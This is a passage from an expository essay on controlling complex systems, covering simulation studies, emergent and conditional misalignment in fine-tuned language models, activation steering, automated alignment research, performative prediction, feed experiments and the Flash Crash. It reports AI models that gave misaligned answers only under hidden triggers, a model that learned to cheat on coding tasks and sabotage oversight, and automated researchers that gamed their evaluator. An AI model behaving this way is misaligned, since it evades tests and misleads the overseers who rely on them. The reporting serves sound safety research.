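Students who understood stocks and flows better had lower costs, but the relationship was moderate and almost disappeared once Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and knowledge of economics. With only 79 students, he couldn't have reliably detected a small effect. Still, his result suggests that teaching managers about stocks and flows would not by itself make them much better at running a warehouse.

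### Realism, experience and training

Simulations differ from real work in many ways. For example, a student who bankrupts a simulated town loses nothing. The usual defence of simulations is that real disasters are worse material for studying error. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, point out that accident investigators start from a bad outcome and look for the mistakes that led to it, although sensible decisions can also end badly and danger looks clearer afterwards. In a simulation, researchers can watch the decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. Dörner and Güss used three simulations to compile a list of 24 typical errors, but they didn't count how often each one occurs, so readers can't tell from the list which errors matter most.

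A more damaging objection is that nobody knows how well the mayors of Lohhausen could have done. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, complains that researchers have used very different simulations, often with no clear way to compare their underlying structure. The results may therefore reflect the peculiarities of the program as much as the abilities of the players. He also notes that hidden variables and conflicting goals come from the experimenter, who decides how much to reveal and what to ask for, rather than from the simulated system. The experimenter therefore caused some of the mayors' difficulties. Funke wants researchers to use systems for which they can calculate the best strategy and measure players against it. Sterman's game at least has a benchmark, so its result is easier to interpret than Lohhausen's.

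Realistic detail can also change the results by itself. Buchner describes an experiment by Jens Beckmann in which two groups controlled the same equations under different labels. One group saw an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges. The other saw a cherry tree, with water, light and warmth to adjust and cherries, leaves and insects to count. The machine group learned a good deal about the system, while the tree group learned nothing, presumably because they thought they already knew how trees work. In another study, participants fought an epidemic that the researchers called smallpox for some and influenza for others. Those who thought they were fighting smallpox took more time and controlled the disease better.

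Experience seems to help operators overall, though the cherry tree is a warning to experienced ones. In one study Buchner reports, aid workers with six to eight years in developing countries and postgraduates about to start the same career ran a simulated region of West Africa. The newcomers more often ignored side effects and thought in single chains of cause and effect. In another study, seven economics lecturers were compared with 30 students. When running a small clothing firm, the lecturers could pursue higher revenue and higher wages together, which the students couldn't. The lecturers did less well with a simulation of nomads in a dry region, where their economics was less useful. When the researchers repeated the comparison with business students as the experts, the business students did better than other students in both simulations, though they knew no more about strategy. Buchner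 considers the results too inconsistent to support a theory, but they give no reason to think that professionals are as helpless as the first-time mayors of Lohhausen.

The evidence on training is less encouraging. Wiebke Putz-Osterloh tested twice whether teaching people to reflect on their own thinking helps them control a system. In the first experiment, participants running the clothing firm answered questions about their past decisions and how they might improve. In the second, participants practised asking themselves questions such as whether they had a precise goal and enough information, and then ran the nomad simulation. According to Buchner, neither group controlled its system any better than people without the exercise. Even if good players reflect more, reflection may be more a sign of doing well than a cause of it. General advice also can't replace specific knowledge, such as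 how long a well takes to run dry.

### Automatic operators

In several of these tasks, even a simple machine can do better than people. Strohhecker mentions a product-launch game in which a naive fixed rule beat the human players in 87% of cases. The rule wasn't based on any insight into the market, but it prevented panicked decisions and monthly changes in priorities.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound depends on how much the controller's actions reflect the system's state, so it limits a machine-learning model in the same way as a person. A language model acting as mayor of Lohhausen would still have only the experimenter's answers to work from. A model could come closer to the limit than most people do, though, because it could easily keep a complete record of past orders and deliveries, which players of the beer game tend not to account for properly. It can also practise on a simulation thousands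 of times, while Strohhecker's students had a single attempt.

Training a model only on records of a real system would be harder. As in Kennaway's simulation, good control can hide cause and effect in the records. In the logs of a well-run reservoir, releases may vary widely while the water level hardly changes, so a model trained on them could treat releases as having no effect on the level. To capture the effect of the sluices, the model would need records of somebody moving them for reasons unrelated to the water. Few reservoir owners would allow that, and the owner of a power grid would be even less willing.

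## What machine-learning components change

A trained model is unusual among complex systems because its owner can read every part of it. The parameters are stored in a file, and the developer wrote the formula that combines them. But nobody can easily infer the model's behaviour from the parameters, which is what Simon meant by complexity. Developers of a single model seldom suffer from causal weakness. A few hundred training examples can change the model's answers on a wide range of subjects, though they often change more than the developer wanted.

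### Entanglement

The bank's programmer could change the rule about income and leave every other rule alone. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues from experience at Google that trained models don't allow such isolated changes. The paper calls this problem *entanglement* and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, the model may use all the other inputs differently. Adding or removing an input, choosing different training data, or adjusting a setting of the training procedure may have the same effect.

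Suppose a model estimates the temperature in a greenhouse from two thermometers whose errors are independent and equally large. The best estimate gives each reading a weight of 0.5. If the owner replaces the first thermometer with one whose error variance is a quarter as large and retrains the model, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The model now relies much less on the second thermometer, even though that thermometer hasn't changed.

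Correcting an input can make a model's output worse. Suppose a model estimates temperature by averaging two thermometers, and has learned to subtract 1 degree because one of them always reads 2 degrees too high. If a technician repairs that thermometer and nobody retrains the model, its estimates will be 1 degree too low. Sculley and colleagues warn about unannounced corrections like this, particularly where one team owns the input and another owns the model.

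"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests keeping models separate and combining their outputs, but improving one model can still make the combined output worse. If two models have independent errors with a variance of 1, the average of their outputs has an error variance of 0.5. Suppose a developer improves the second model until its error variance is 0.81, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first. The error variance of the average rises to about 0.68.

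Entanglement goes further inside a model, because the same parameters help to produce every output. Suppose a model gives an input a score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x,$$

where $x$ is a list of numbers describing the input, $w$ is the list of parameters, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the score for $x$ falls short of its target by $e$, a training step adds $\eta e x$ to $w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The score for any other input $z$ then changes by

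$$\eta e\,(x \cdot z).$$

The correction spreads to other inputs in proportion to their overlap with $x$. Inputs with no overlap keep their scores, and the scores of those with negative overlap move the opposite way. For a very small step, roughly the same formula holds in a large neural network, except that $x$ and $z$ stand for how sensitive each output is to each parameter. Two subjects that a person would think are unrelated may overlap heavily in this sense.

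### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-known side effect of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They *fine-tuned* language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training the finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers included no warning about it, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

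The models learned to write insecure code, as intended. But on subjects unrelated to programming, they also praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples.

Two control groups helped narrow down the cause. One set of models was trained on the same requests, but with secure code in the answers. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the original test questions, so training on insecure code was not enough to cause the misalignment. It seemed to matter that the answers would harm a user who hadn't asked for insecure code.

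The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, but even those 48 questions were meant to probe for bad behaviour, so neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would get a misaligned answer. Among the models, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

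Later experiments found the effect well beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in every field caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when they trained o3-mini, another OpenAI model, using only scores for its own answers and no examples of bad ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of test questions outside those fields.

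Other researchers have found the effect much less dependable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it with insecure code in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models twice each, and the effect appeared in both runs for only two, the ones with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and in one run for three more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to trivial features of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost instantly, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Developers therefore can't assume either that narrow training will corrupt a model or that it won't.

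### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the spread in terms of *personas*. A model trained to continue text from the internet and books learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes such advice more likely, including the imitation of malicious speakers. Those speakers also said many other malicious things in the original text, so the model becomes worse in general.

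Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that the effect is closer to ordinary generalisation from examples. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and recorded the original model's *activations* for each one, which are the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They then measured the distance between each question's activations and the average for the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to answer more harmfully when this distance was smaller, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This fits the overlap formula. It is also hard to reconcile with a wholesale change of persona, because models that were simply instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

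The correlation makes single answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and reported it for the model layer where it was strongest. They found that adding a few random word fragments to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were. The average score for a single question typically varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data predicted almost none of this variation. A more elaborate measure, fitted to answers from the misaligned model, predicted it better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

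Still, if a developer can measure the distance before fine-tuning, the side effects are partly foreseeable. A developer planning to train a model on questionable data could at least work out which subjects to check first.

### Editing facts and steering activations

Instead of training on examples, a developer can change a model's internals directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for editing single facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It treats one layer of the model as a table $W$ that turns a pattern of activations $k$, which stands for the tower, into a pattern that carries information about it. To get a new pattern $v$ instead, a simplified version of the method changes the table to

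$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{k \cdot k}.$$

The new table turns $k$ into exactly $v$, but it also shifts the result for any other pattern $q$ by $(v - Wk)$ times $(k \cdot q)/(k \cdot k)$. If that ratio is 0.3 for the pattern of another Paris landmark, the result for that landmark shifts by 30% of the change made for $k$. The full method chooses the edit to disturb common patterns as little as possible.

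An edit can also spread too little. Roi Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that edited models often failed to update other facts that follow from the new one. A model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still give directions to it from the Louvre.

*Steering* adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. To find useful patterns, Wang and colleagues trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into many separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had grown most active after fine-tuning on bad advice, tried steering with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned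 models suppressed such answers.

Wang and colleagues could steer the model only so far, because strong steering makes a model incoherent. They stopped at the point where 10% of answers no longer made sense, which would be a high rate for a commercial product. The features also had different side effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a feature connected with sarcasm could make it state more falsehoods.

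Steering a model can have the opposite of its intended effect. Li and colleagues studied a model that gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the pattern most associated with misalignment in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%. They then removed a pattern taken from a copy of the same original model that had been trained on insecure code, and the rate rose to 15.28%. An operator who had tested the second pattern only on the insecure-code model would have expected its removal to reduce misalignment.

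### Forecasting the average but not the ability

Developers can forecast one thing about a new model quite well, which is its average *loss*. For a language model, this measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the average loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i.$$

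Kolt and colleagues explain that the loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. In simplified form, $L = aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is computing power and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $b$ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by about 11%. A developer can therefore measure the loss of a few small models and use the results to estimate the loss of a large one.

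Average loss is predictable partly because it covers so many tokens of so many kinds, which also makes it a poor guide to any one ability. If one token in 100,000 belonged to the answer to a multiplication problem, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at multiplication with hardly any change in its average loss. Kolt and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which was larger than earlier models but had much the same design, and which in 2020 turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few demonstrations in its instructions.

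In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the way researchers measure them. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{50}$.

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
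|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 21.8% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

When researchers score a model only on whole answers, they see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though scoring single tokens shows steady improvement. The choice of scoring method may therefore explain the apparent jump.

This explains some jumps but doesn't solve the practical problem, because people who use a model to write a program or a prescription usually need the whole answer to be right. A forecaster who expects 98% accuracy per token, give or take one percentage point, can predict only that between 22% and 61% of whole answers will be correct. Measuring accuracy per token also helps only with abilities that somebody has thought to test.

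Expert judgement has not been a good substitute. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the very hard mathematical problems in the FrontierMath collection to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. Tao's expectation was based on intuition about the problems' difficulty rather than a forecast from measured scores.

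### Why a model that passes may fail in use

Developers who can't predict a side effect can still test for it. Wang and colleagues found a remedy for emergent misalignment that seemed to pass such tests. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice was unrelated to the code that had caused the problem.

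Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of remedy with questions that resembled the original training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

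The gap was much larger when they mixed harmless conversation into the insecure code. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but 25.0% of those in the Python format. They call this *conditional misalignment*. The cue needn't be technical. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

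A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, so that the model won't learn it as a general habit. In one test, the training examples nudged a model towards answering as Adolf Hitler, and the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, presumably because the two instructions share many words.

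One of Betley's original controls now looks less reliable. After training on insecure code presented as educational, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, passed the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues knew what was in the training data, so they knew which cues to try. A company that trains on billions of documents doesn't have that advantage. But the remedies also often reduced misalignment when the cues were present, and a developer who knows the remedies' limits may still be right to use them.

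Tests can also miss rare failures, even if the test questions perfectly match real ones. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a test of 800 answers has a 92% chance of finding no failures. A service that uses the model to give ten million answers a day would produce about 1,000 failures in that time.

### What developers can do with a model that nobody can do with a society

The developer of a model can copy the whole system exactly, intervene on one copy, and put the same questions to both. Forrester, by contrast, could test a housing policy only in a simulated city, and Salganik's team had to recruit thousands of people so that it could watch one small market develop eight times. The experiments on insecure code depended on this ability to compare copies. Schreiber and Goldstein trained matching copies on secure and insecure code, repeated the training with different random choices,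 and judged over a million responses. An operator who doesn't know which way a lever works, as in Bania's example, can try it on a copy and then delete the copy.

Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model, because they routinely save *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters at intervals during training. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much of the intended skill a model had at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. The average was 93% across the seven training runs where misalignment appeared. One run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 100% after 8 of 40 steps. The lowest figure was 75%, which might be too low for a paying customer.

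The method works only as well as the test that picks the checkpoint. "Detectable" here meant a statistically significant difference from the copy trained on secure code, and a real difference can be too small to reach significance. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried hostile prompts, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted them about as well as its secure counterpart, but the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. Some operators, such as OpenAI's customers using GPT-4o, can't get checkpoints. For that model, the researchers lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the skill. Restoring an old model also doesn't undo what people have already done on the new one's advice.

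Inspecting a model's internals can reveal problems that tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test too, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

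Such a feature might work as an early warning, but Wang and colleagues had an easy case because they already knew that the model misbehaved, and the fine-tuning had been short and narrow. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the search for features without using the misalignment questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most, but somebody would have had to read through the list and recognise their significance.

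### Automated repair

Copying and repetition help most when machines do the experiments. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an automated agent that reduced several safety failures by fine-tuning, with very little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took the idea much further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to run a small research programme on each of ten known failures.

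For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate evaluator, and shared the result with the others before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

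If a model scored $s_0$ on a test before training and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved is

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers maximised the geometric mean of these shares. Under this measure, a method can't score well by fixing only one symptom. For example, a method that achieves 80% on two tests and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

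| Failure | What the model does wrong | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine the answer | 60% |
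| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For each failure, the best method also improved the score on a further test that the automated researchers did not know about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in multi-turn conversations with an automated auditor. This evidence counts against the argument that operators can't control what trained models do. In all ten cases, someone named a fault, and a search that used fairly few resources found an intervention that reduced it without obvious damage elsewhere.

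Chen and colleagues also compared the machines' methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, and the machines' methods did better on all seven failures the humans tackled. The humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, so the comparison mainly shows the value of trying about 150 methods. The winning scores are also somewhat too high, since the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck.

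The main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The researchers knew that fixing one failure can worsen another, so they treated all ten together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. The failures were still entangled, but this approach let the researchers measure the side effects and select against them.

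That works only for side effects that somebody measures. The three tests of general ability would not have shown, for example, that a model had become worse at translation. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. When they let the automated researchers work towards a single test, the gains didn't generalise, so the result depends on several good tests for each failure.

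The automated researchers also cheated, and a monitor detected this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some they disguised training data that imitated the tests. None of the methods the paper reports came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher model that optimized more strongly for its score might tamper with the evaluation itself.

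The search may not stay this fast either. A half-hour experiment is enough when a failure shows up in a short conversation. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and an automated researcher could then test only a handful of remedies in the time it now takes to test hundreds. It would also have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

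## AI systems acting on people and on one another

People and other companies' software react to what a deployed model does, whereas the questions in a fixed test stay the same whatever the model answers. For example, drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there, and a shop's pricing program responds to a neighboring shop's prices. How much influence a deployed model has, and whether anyone can control the result, depends on how strong these reactions are.

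### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kolt and colleagues mention programs that estimate house prices. The estimates influence what people pay, and the sale prices become data for the next estimates.

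Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Suppose a website predicts the average price of some product, and the average it then observes is 10 plus $\varepsilon$ times its last prediction. If it retrains every month to minimise squared error, it will always predict the average it has just observed, so

$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the prediction in month $t$. The table starts from a prediction of 0.

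| $\varepsilon$ | Month 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | Settles at 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Rises by 10 a month |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | 61.1 | Rises ever faster |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | Settles at 6.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Alternates forever |

When retraining settles, the average price is $10/(1-\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this is 20, double the average of 10 without the website. Nobody chose this price, and because the website's predictions are now exactly right, a developer who checked only their accuracy would see nothing wrong.

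Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point *performatively stable*, because retraining on the data that the model produces gives back the same model. They proved that retraining always reaches a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters, where the shift is the average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the best model. $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or the data change. The condition requires people to react weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly the data determine it. For half the squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the condition becomes the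 $\varepsilon < 1$ of the example. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining gap by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the gap halves every month, and eight months reduce a gap of 20 to less than 0.1.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the prediction swings between 0 and 1 forever, and more data won't help. The same would happen to a traffic app if every warning of a jam cleared the road and every all-clear filled it.

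Even a stable model may not be the best one. Suppose that 70% of a group of risky borrowers would default anyway, and that each percentage point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point. Retraining settles at a prediction of 76.7%, and 76.7% of the group do default. The bank's mean squared error is then about 0.179. If it instead predicted 90%, then 80% would default, and the error would fall to 0.170. The bank gains by exaggerating, because a more extreme prediction makes the outcome more certain. (These numbers fit the biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to make the same point.)

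Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and best models are close together if people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that the two kinds of model can otherwise be far apart, and develop ways to search for the best model directly. But "best" here means the smallest loss for whoever deploys the model, and the bank in the example reduces that loss by pushing more borrowers into default.

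The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often the bank has used it before. This assumption fails when people have learned to distrust a forecast or have moved house because of one. The paper's test used real credit records but simulated applicants' reactions with a formula, so it provides little evidence of how large $\varepsilon$ is in practice.

### What feeds do to political attitudes

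Social media feeds are a good place to measure how strongly people react to what an AI system shows them, because ranking models select what billions of people read. Around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly selected consenting users. They published the first results in 2023.

Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranking with a list of the latest posts for three months. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including how they felt about the other party, did not measurably change. In a second experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but again their attitudes did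 not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had chosen in advance.

Each of these experiments had more than 20,000 participants, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The operator could reliably change what people saw, but this had little effect on their opinions.

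Two later studies of X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension that reordered the feed on the user's own computer, so they didn't need the company's help. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down. The 1,256 participants used it for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

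In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several questions, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but people who switched the other way didn't move back. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

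This asymmetry may explain much of the disagreement. Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiments had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers turned it off. If a feed changes whom people follow and what they believe early on, turning it off later won't reveal those effects. Similarly, a few extra cars can start a motorway jam that doesn't clear when they are removed.

The kind of change also matters. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, while Facebook's chronological feed changed many things at once, and an increase in untrustworthy content may have offset a decrease in uncivil content. The studies also differed in platform, year and questions. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on how people felt about the other party, but Piccardi and colleagues did, so the two studies of X don't fully support each other. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that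 Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group wasn't using the normal ranking either.

Experiments of this kind can't show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed, because only a tiny share of users takes part, and the participants' friends, the newspapers and the politicians carry on as before. Suppose a new feed would warm one person's feelings by 2 points, and each point of warming among the people they follow adds another half a point. Changing everybody's feed would then warm each person's feelings by $2/(1-0.5) = 4$ points. If politicians responded with harsher rhetoric, the total might be less than 2. The experiments also last only a few weeks, which is too short to see whether an effect builds up or fades. The null results are therefore good evidence that a platform can't quickly change a settled user's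 politics by reordering the feed, but weak evidence about what ranked feeds have done to politics since their introduction.

### Six minutes in May 2010

Programs react to one another much faster than people do. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a reconstruction that September. The trading programs involved followed rules that people had written, but no rule instructed them to cause a crash.

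1. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already falling over the Greek debt crisis, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They never hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce what they had accumulated.
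3. This selling added to the volume of trading, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Prices fell further.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.
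6. In the market for individual shares, many firms' systems had meanwhile paused or withdrawn. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The third step is a feedback loop of the same form as the website's. Let $V_t$ be the volume in minute $t$ and $B$ the ordinary volume, and suppose each contract that the program sells leads to $k$ contracts of trading in all, because buyers sell it on. Then

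$$V_t = B + 0.09\,k\,V_{t-1}.$$

Volume settles at 1.8 times its ordinary level if $k$ is 5, but if $k$ is 12 it grows every minute until the program runs out of contracts or somebody stops it. The person who typed in "9%" couldn't know which would happen, because $k$ depended on other firms' programs and on how many real buyers were left.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, and found that high-frequency traders behaved on the afternoon of the crash much as they had on the days before. Those traders didn't start the crash, but they made it worse by competing with slower traders for the few remaining buyers. Someone who had studied only their programs would have had no warning of the crash, because the change was in the market around them.

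A fault in the selling program also explains a good deal of the crash. It sold without regard to price, and a limit on how far the price could fall would probably have stopped it early. The same company had sold a similar number of contracts in the preceding year with more attention to price and timing, and that sale took over five hours instead of about 20 minutes. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to related charges. The program or Sarao's orders may have been necessary for the crash, but neither would have been enough in a market with plenty of patient buyers. Removing one bad program therefore doesn't guarantee that the next one will be harmless.

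### High prices without an agreement

The Flash Crash was over in minutes. Interaction can also keep a market in a bad state for as long as the programs run. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms that leave their prices to a simple learning program. The program knows nothing about economics and can't communicate with its rival. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of how much profit will eventually follow from charging price $p$ in situation $s$, where the situation is what both firms charged last time. After each sale it updates the entry:

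$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random price.

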